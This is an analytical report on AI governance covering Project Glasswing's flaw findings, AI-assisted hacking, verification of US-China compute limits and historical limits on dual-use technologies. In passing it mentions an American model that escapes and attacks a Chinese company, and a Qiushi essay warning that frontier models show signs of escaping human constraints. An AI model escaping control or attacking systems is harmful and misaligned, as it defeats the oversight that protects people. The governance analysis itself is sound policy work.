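*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling how AI develops and spreads becomes less feasible as more developers can build advanced systems, and that such control also blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. By June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were urging organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) takes this to mean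 that the agencies no longer thought it possible to limit powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

Toner admits that preparation may fail. If AI improves very quickly, several new threats could arrive before defenders have dealt with the first. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and defenders would have no warning. She is less hopeful that people could adapt to a loss of control, because they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

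### Defences that take longer than the lag

The main objection to relying on preparation is that some defences take longer to build than a capability takes to spread. The patch for DNA screening took ten months, longer than most estimates of that lag, even though it only changed software. A new vaccine also needs trials and factories.

Suppose a biological defence takes 24 months to build and an open-weight model matches the dangerous ability after six. People are then exposed for 18 months. If a restriction delays the open-weight model by six months, they are exposed for 12. As long as work on the defence continues, each month of delay removes a month of exposure, up to 18 months. This favours longer restrictions in biology than in computer security.

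Restrictions may hold for longer in biology, because filtering training data works better there than it does against hacking. An attacker also needs materials and laboratory skills, which don't get 13 times cheaper every year.

Toner's position is compatible with much of this. Her defences include screening key services and materials, and she says her view isn't far from that of people who would delay open releases by a year or two. She objects to plans that work only if the restriction never fails. But if a defence takes ten years to develop, a two-year delay still leaves a long period of danger, and neither she nor her opponents have a good answer to that. The best available response is to start early on measures that would be useful anyway, such as protective equipment and disease monitoring. These also help against natural outbreaks, so governments can pay for them without knowing which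 capability will spread next.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, was a practical test of the idea in computer security. It gave selected organisations staged access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. By 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company concluded that progress was now limited by how quickly people could check, report and repair flaws rather than by how quickly they could find them.

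Much of the world's software is open source, and small groups of maintainers, often volunteers, look after it. Three counts of the flaws reported to maintainers all show few repairs. They come from an article reposted on longform.social, from Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and from the security company VulnCheck, which examined Anthropic's own ledger about five months after the launch:

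| Date in 2026 | Source | Flaws reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | longform.social | 530, high or critical only | 75 | 14% |
| June | Cloud Security Alliance | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| About September | VulnCheck | 2,298, without withdrawn reports and duplicates | 202 | 9% |

The counts cover different sets of flaws, so the changing percentages do not show a trend. If the June and September repairs are comparable, maintainers fixed about 105 flaws in three months. At that rate, they would need about five years to fix the other 2,096 in the last count, though they may have fixed some without anyone recording it. According to VulnCheck, 9.8 percent of findings had reached a maintainer, which implies a total of about 26,000, many of which people still had to check.

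Maintainers were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. Several asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. An organisation with its own engineers could do much better. Rose reports in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic has since said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the repaired software.

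In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic has withheld the details outsiders would need to judge its results. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers may already have been able to find many of the same flaws, and the defenders' head start was shorter than Anthropic supposed.

### PHP and the rise in attacks

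In October 2026 website owners had almost no head start on attackers. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before sites installed the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

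By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The first five days went better than many had feared. A fix existed, and the difficulty was installing it on an enormous number of servers run by different people.

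Publishing a fix can help attackers because it reveals that a flaw exists. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. An attacker who starts from a fix doesn't need a model good enough to discover the flaw. A delay before attackers get such a model then gives users little protection, and their safety depends on how fast the update reaches them.

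On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The rise began about five months after Project Glasswing did, which fits a lag of four to seven months, but the timing alone doesn't establish the cause. Attackers who buy resold access to a closed model don't have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

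The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This supports Toner's emphasis on preparation, since organisations can adopt such practices without access to a frontier model. It also suggests that many organisations had not adopted them despite years of warnings.

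### When a head start is long enough

Defenders have to repair a flaw and install the repair before attackers can find it. Suppose attackers get the necessary ability after *L* days, a repair takes *R* days, and half of the remaining systems install it every 30 days. If *L* is at least *R*, the share of systems still exposed when the attackers arrive is:

(1/2)^((*L* − *R*) / 30)

If *L* is less than *R*, every system is exposed. The table gives the results for lags of about three months, six to seven months and a year:

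| Time to repair | Lag of 90 days | Lag of 200 days | Lag of 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 90 days | 100% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 180 days | 100% | 63% | 1.4% |

With a repair time of 180 days, extending the lag from 90 to 200 days still leaves most systems exposed. Also cutting the repair time to 90 days would reduce the exposed share to 8 percent. Funding maintainers can therefore be as valuable as a longer restriction. The formula underestimates how long the last few systems stay exposed, because some hospital equipment and old routers never receive an update. A company that runs its software on its own servers can repair flaws much faster, because it can update the software for all its customers at once.

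The other consideration is whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model. An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to repair nearly all of them. Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in a program and defenders repair 950. If attackers later find a tenth of the remaining 50, they still have five to choose from. But a proper repair is permanent, and developers can run the model on new code before they release it. Over time, a model of that strength should have fewer flaws left to find.

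At present, AI that writes reliable patches would help defenders more than AI that only finds flaws, because patching causes most of the delay. OpenAI sent proposed patches with its Linux findings for this reason, but maintainers still have to check that each patch works and doesn't break anything else. Each stronger model will also find flaws that the last one missed. If a new model arrives every two months and maintainers need six months to deal with its findings, their backlog will keep growing even if attackers always stay six months behind.

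## Whether rivals could agree on a limit and check it

A restriction loses its effect within months mainly because other developers keep going. If they all accepted the same limit, a dangerous ability would spread more slowly and nobody would fall behind. But even in a stag hunt, where both sides do best by cooperating, each side holds back only if it is confident that the other will, and the US and Chinese governments have little trust in each other. An agreement between them would need terms that inspectors can check, and would have to leave each side enough time to react if the other cheated.

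### The terms of an agreement

The parties to a limit have to decide what it covers, what brings it into force, who judges compliance, what happens after a breach and how it ends. Two proposals from July 2026 differ on these points. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap the compute used in any one training run. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario, meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which a US-Chinese deal called Plan A delays superintelligence until 2040.

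| | Finke's cap | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The compute in any one training run | Frontier development, which stops for five years |
| What triggers the limit | The agreement's entry into force | AI that matches top human experts, which arrives in 2035 in the scenario |
| Who judges | A new organisation proposes conditions for raising the cap, and the signatories accept or reject them | Inspectors, who can also draw on public records of AI research |
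| After a breach | Mostly a loss of reputation | Either government can halt the chips |
| How it ends | Within five years the signatories agree on conditions; otherwise they extend the cap by two years or drop it | Development restarts in 2040 |

Under Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either the US or Chinese government stop them at any time. The blog compares these rules to American controls on addictive medicines, which put little direct burden on patients. The comparison is fair for the registers and inspections, but not for the shared off switch. A government could use the switch in a dispute over Taiwan as well as after a breach of the agreement, and by then hospitals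 and banks might depend on those chips. China has already objected to a milder idea. It rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026).

Finke also looked at how eight earlier arms-control and environmental regimes end. None includes a definition of success that would end the whole agreement. Their terms for ending mostly cover how a dissatisfied country may leave. This omission matters more for AI, because a cap that outlasts its purpose delays medicines and other benefits.

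Each obvious way to end a cap has a drawback. A fixed date is easy to check, but companies that expect the cap to lapse will spend the final months preparing to develop quickly once it does. If the cap ended after a period without serious AI incidents, anyone who wanted to keep it would have a reason to cause one. A condition based on progress in safety would be the most accurate, but nobody knows how to write it. Finke mentions a trial in which paid testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. In a public challenge, several people did so within five days.

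Finke would start with the cap and work out the conditions while it is in force. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. A country could withdraw with four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as a non-member suddenly acquiring enough chips to compete. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The plan's weakness is that the signatories have to agree twice. By the second time, some countries' positions will have improved and others' will have worsened, so they will want different conditions.

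### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes starting with the chips, which are harder to disguise than a research project. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. These inspections would require permission but no new technology. Later, a chip could report its position by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay shows roughly how far away it is, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers.

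| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Does it exist now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips that leave a declared site, and new ones from known factories | Chips that someone hid before the count began | Yes, if governments admit inspectors |
| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared hardware at known sites | Unknown sites and, without further tools, what the chips are calculating | Yes, on the same condition |
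| Checking what chips are used for | A forbidden training run on declared chips | Anything on hidden chips | Only in early forms |
| Intelligence gathering | Large building projects, unusual power use, secret purchases | Small sites, and work spread across many ordinary ones | Yes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation that staff know about, including secret research | Projects with few staff, or loyal or frightened ones | Yes, with strong precedents |

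A miscount of chips matters more when the limit is low. Inspectors are quite likely to overlook 10,000 H100 chips, since smugglers probably took more chips than that into China in 2024 alone. Running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, those chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in the draft superintelligence agreement, in about three days, but they would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁶. A high limit is therefore much easier to check, but it also permits more dangerous models.

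### Checking what the chips are doing

A data centre's declared chips might be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. To show which, its operator could keep a log of every job and save copies of the work at intervals. Inspectors would then pick stretches of the work at random, run them again and compare the results. They would need to rerun only a small share. If the operator falsified 300 stretches and each had a 1 percent chance of selection, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Finding somewhere to rerun the work would be harder, because both governments would have to trust that the machines there don't leak secrets.

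Inspectors could also divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. This would hinder large training runs, in which chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, but not chatbots, whose answers are only text. Scher and Thiergart think the method needs only small changes to existing technology. It would work better with a high limit, since one group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months.

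A third option is to place a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip, where it could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Start-ups are working on related tools. Lucid Computing's software reports whether a chip is training a model, and Amodo Design re-runs samples of a data centre's work. Free Times points out that neither method can find a hidden data centre, and that both rely on the goodwill of whoever is being inspected.

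These tools were still not ready in December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a summary by a blogger who says he is not an expert (David (in Somerville), 2026). He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. That would stop the everyday use of existing models, which most supporters of a pause want to preserve. Better tools would make a pause much less disruptive, so governments have a reason to develop them before deciding whether to pause.

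War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that each additional assurance may expose valuable secrets, and that AI will let inspectors infer more from the same logs. A government may then allow less access just as the monitoring becomes good enough to rely on. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the trade-off between assurance and secrecy among the main challenges. It also lists the burden of proving a negative, since a country can't show inspectors that it has no chips beyond those it has declared.

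### Training runs, research ideas and misuse

A frontier training run needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide, but a better training algorithm may fit on a few pages. Its inventor can test it on a handful of chips and carry it to another country in her head. To stop such work, inspectors would have to depend on interviews and informants.

Misuse of an existing model is even harder to observe. Inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by its neutron readings, but a model's weights give off no comparable signal, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) explains. A criminal running an open-weight model on a rented server may use no more compute than a shop running a customer-service chatbot. To monitor use properly, inspectors would need to know where every copy of the model is, which nobody knows for open-weight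 models.

Training is becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because chips spend much of reinforcement learning generating text, as they do when serving customers.

### How soon a cheat could catch up

Suppose two countries freeze the frontier, but one secretly keeps a project with a tenth of the compute that the best model took to train. At first the project can't match that model. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite for their draft agreement, the same chips achieve three times as much after one year and nine times as much after two. The project catches up after *t* years, when 3ᵗ = 10:

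*t* = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Secret project's compute, as a share of the best model's | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows by half each year | Efficiency triples and the project doubles its compute each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 8 months | 1.7 years | 5 months |
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 5.7 years | 1.3 years |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 11.4 years | 2.6 years |

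The middle column gives the strongest reason to restrict research as well as training, though research is harder to monitor. A secret team would probably make slower progress anyway, because the threefold rate comes from thousands of people who learn from one another and run large experiments.

The same arithmetic applies to a cap on compute. To hold abilities steady at the threefold rate, the parties would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. After five years, the cap would be 1/243 of its original level. A training run that once needed 10,000 chips would then need about 41, which would fit in six servers in an ordinary office.

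### The test in *Agreements Have a Clock*

If a rival breaks the agreement but catches up slowly, the other side has time to notice and respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time an agreement needs. Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

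In an agreed pause, both countries stop developing AI but keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to match the leader's paused models. If it waits one year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover cheating and restart its own programme, even though the gap between the two countries' models stays the same during the pause.

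Let *w* be this window in months, and *m* the rate at which inspectors would discover a cheat, in findings a month. The chance that they do so in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race and gets 1. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as:

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × *e*^(−*mw*) + 1 × (1 − *e*^(−*mw*))

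This simplifies to *m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*, so a shorter window calls for more monitoring.

Each country also pays 27*m* for monitoring, and the agreement is worth only 1.5 more to it than a race, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 6.9 months. In the example, the window becomes shorter than that after 18.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement, even if both had kept to it.

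Other assumptions move the date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal amounts of safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
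| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | It never holds |

The monitoring doesn't have to be very good to deter cheating. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of catching a country that cheats in time is enough, because the country would lose so much by ending up in a race. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A government that feared one successful breakout more than it valued the agreement would want a much better chance of detection.

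Gan invented the payoffs, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The example also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only the final result matters, the follower has gained nothing. How soon the follower passes the leader matters if a country could use a temporary lead, for example to break into its rival's computer systems.

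The leader's threat to restart also has to be believable. Gan repeats the calculation with an 80 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, close to the risk the AI Futures Project fears. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, even after catching the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. This changes only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less deadly. A government that believes the strongest arguments for a pause may therefore be the least able to deter a rival from breaking it.

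### Whether Plan A passes

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. Gan analyzes a 36-month pause but doesn't calculate when Plan A would fail, saying only that whether it lasts would depend on cheaper monitoring, faster responses and verified safety research. The closest calculation is for a 72-month pause with slower AI progress. That agreement can hold until month 19, or until month 28 if both countries do matching safety research. If similar numbers applied to Plan A, it would fail long before 2040.

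An AI agreement has features that Gan's example lacks. If either government can halt the declared chips at once, a government that cheats can use only its hidden chips. Public research and audited data centres might also make monitoring much cheaper. A limit on new chips would help most directly, because the growing stock of chips shortens the window.

But Plan A also lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, so the two countries might be almost equal when the pause began. In Gan's model, an agreement between equals is harder to sustain because a country that cheats has no gap to close before it pulls ahead. Such an agreement could hold for 12.4 months if a country needed a 12-month lead to win decisively, but it could not hold at all if a six-month lead were enough. Openness about research makes cheating easier to spot, but it also gives a country that cheats a better starting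 point.

Political obstacles may matter more than any of these numbers. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and self-interest.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the same two steps but calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The AI commitments in both versions lack a limit on development and any inspections.

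The incident channel could still be useful. If an American model escaped and attacked a Chinese company, a quick call might prevent Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. But each government would decide for itself what to report, so the channel could not be used to check compliance.

Trump had ruled out more than this on the morning of the talks. He wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position, according to KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Xi was more cautious and said AI must develop under human control. Yet a Chinese government spokesperson had dismissed Amodei's slowdown proposal as an unfair attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. The objection has some force because Amodei wants chip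 controls alongside the slowdown.

Beijing has sometimes seemed more interested in talks than Washington. After an earlier summit in May, China announced the AI dialogue as a formal result, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

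An essay in a party journal is some evidence that some Chinese officials see a danger, though it is not an offer to negotiate. The planned law may matter more in practice, because Beijing would need legal powers over its own companies before it could promise another government that they would observe a limit.

American analysts disagree about what to do with this opening. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before a Trump-Xi summit, McGuire expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends a narrow dialogue and the strictest possible export controls. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the government to use the dialogue to draw up joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", a more modest aim than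 a joint limit.

Work on verification is a sensible place to start because it takes years and commits neither side to a limit. Researchers from China, the United States and Europe have already written about it together in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses methods based on oversight, technical proofs and the computing infrastructure itself. The researchers consider some of these methods much more mature than others, and want both countries to be able to trust the research behind them.

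### Possible agreements, from easiest to hardest

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest limit to agree on. The Biological Weapons Convention already has 189 parties, and neither government wants a terrorist to start a pandemic. Detecting a secret state programme would be very difficult, because it might need only a small laboratory and a modest model. Measures against private misuse are easier to check. Each government could require DNA companies to screen their orders and let the other government test the companies with disguised orders. Both could also require developers to filter hazardous biology out of open-weight models. Such an agreement would do more to reduce biological misuse by private actors than any of the agreements that are harder to reach, but it would not cover hacking unless the parties added it.

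Shared testing requires more trust. The two countries could compare methods for finding dangerous abilities, or let each other test a model inside a secure part of a chip that hides the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would also exclude some information from the exchange, including techniques for making models disclose sensitive data and specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. Testing could reveal before release that an open-weight model's safeguards are weak, but it would prevent misuse by criminals in both countries only if the developer then had to fix the model or withhold it.

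A joint speed limit is even harder, because each government would have to know about the other's unreleased models. One possible first step, examined in War on the Rocks, is for countries to declare every training run above a set size and allow monitoring of it, without any cap. This would make surprises less likely, but a country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join. Some cheating would matter less under a speed limit than under a full pause, because the honest side would still be developing AI and a single hidden training run would bring a smaller advantage. A speed limit would delay new hacking abilities for criminals as well as governments, but would not affect models already in circulation.

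A full pause needs nearly all the conditions for a verifiable limit at once, including a reliable count of chips, some control over research and a window for responding to violations that stays open for years. Criminals would have no new, stronger models to download or steal, but they would keep the ones they have. Each country's police and the defenders of the systems under attack would have to stop them.

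## What earlier limits on dual-use technology achieved

Governments and scientists have often tried to limit a dangerous technology while rivals were free to continue. The five most cited cases, taken together, contradict both the claim that restraint always fails against competition and the claim that it works whenever the danger is clear. A sixth attempt, to stop biologists from creating mirror bacteria, is still under way.

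### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he held off after colleagues objected. Participants at a 1973 conference then decided to make their concerns public, according to *A Controversy On Tape*.

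In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as giving bacteria self-copying DNA with genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second as joining self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses. Nobody could enforce the request, but there is no known violation. The pause lasted about seven months.

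In February 1975, a meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, replaced most of the pause with graded rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out the two principles behind them: researchers should plan containment as part of every experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants. Europeans, who might have carried on as rivals, also helped write the rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines on both continents.

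The rules delayed some research, as some scientists had feared. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that at an earlier Asilomar meeting, Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would slow cancer research and said "it behooves us to accept some risk". In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to work at a military laboratory in England because it needed the highest level of containment. The start-up Genentech cloned the gene first by using synthetic DNA, which the rules treated more leniently. Under competitive pressure, a team in San Francisco used a DNA carrier before NIH had certified it and had to repeat the work.

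NIH tested the danger by putting DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli*, and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus. The agency began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s and soon exempted most experiments. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy that would replace the remaining rules and extend oversight to all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research".

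The accidents feared at Asilomar never happened, so nobody can tell how much harm the rules prevented. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so their success is evidence about preventing accidents among cooperative researchers but is little evidence about preventing deliberate misuse.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. His advisers thought the weapons added little to nuclear deterrence. They also feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

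The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspections. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that it took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting, and that states organised the convention while individual scientists organised the meeting. The convention allows research for protective and peaceful purposes, so very little useful work was lost. Part of Fort Detrick, the main American weapons laboratory, became a cancer research centre.

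The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug company. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

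American restraint therefore did not lead the Soviet Union to hold back. But there is little evidence of leakage, which would mean that the Soviet Union expanded its programme because the Americans had stopped. The United States still had nuclear weapons, so stopping did not leave it defenceless.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning that an agreement without credible checks may provide little security. Negotiators spent years on a plan to add inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared they would expose companies' secrets. The convention is still in force.

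### Cryptography

In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily export encryption programs only if the keys were at most 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995, a French researcher broke a 40-bit message in eight days with machines at his institute and nearby universities. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys Americans could buy at home were 2⁸⁸ times as hard to break.

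Foreign developers had no reason to accept the same limit. The mathematics was public, and software could be sent abroad in minutes. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code in a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. By 1999, companies in 35 other countries offered more than 800 encryption products. The US government had also proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which provided strong encryption but gave officials a spare key, and hardly anyone wanted it.

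American companies lost sales under US export controls on strong encryption, and many of their customers had weaker protection than they could have had. The Clinton administration lifted most of the controls in January 2000, when online commerce needed strong encryption and courts were questioning whether the government could restrict the publication of code. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weakened encryption made for export, which programmers had never removed.

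The controls did not keep strong encryption from anyone determined to get it, but they may still have given American intelligence agencies several years of easier eavesdropping.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research can make a virus or other agent more harmful or easier to spread. Scientists use it to study how pathogens evolve and to develop vaccines. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding such work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but NIH later let ten continue, including work on mice for testing MERS treatments. These exceptions suggest that the original pause was too broad. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

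It never applied to private money or to foreign laboratories without American grants. Nobody knows how much work moved to them.

A presidential order suspended funding again in May 2025, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) made the prohibition more permanent. It bars federal money for research likely to make an agent significantly more dangerous to society. If the danger is only a possibility, researchers can get funding after an independent body reviews the project, normally within 90 days. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern, so a federally funded team may still use AI to design a new agent as long as the team doesn't build it.

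The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) thinks the definitions in the gain-of-function policy are so broad that they will hinder the response to future outbreaks. It would prefer spending on safer laboratories and better training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The amount of useful research the policy stops will depend on the reviewers, because they must predict what an experiment will produce to decide whether it is prohibited.

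### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onwards. The authority would have the right to inspect any country, and no government could veto punishing a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union had no bombs yet and wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first. The plan never took effect, so it prevented no useful nuclear work. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

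*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how AI researchers have interpreted this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe see the period as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. Boudreaux concludes that a rival will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in another country's advantage. China objects to a slowdown combined with chip controls on much the same grounds.

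More modest limits did better. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their nuclear material, while civilian nuclear power continued. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors visited bases and watched the gates of one missile plant in each country around the clock. The ban took nothing away from civilians, and both militaries kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States left the treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile and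 complaining that the treaty did not bind China.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria might not be able to stop it, because they recognise molecules by their shape.

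In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria, concluded that nobody should. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, warn that these bacteria could cause lethal infections in many species and spread through ecosystems. Drugs could protect some people, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems. They want to ban research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, as well as the production of a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. Work on individual mirror molecules would continue, because they are useful in medicines that the body breaks down slowly.

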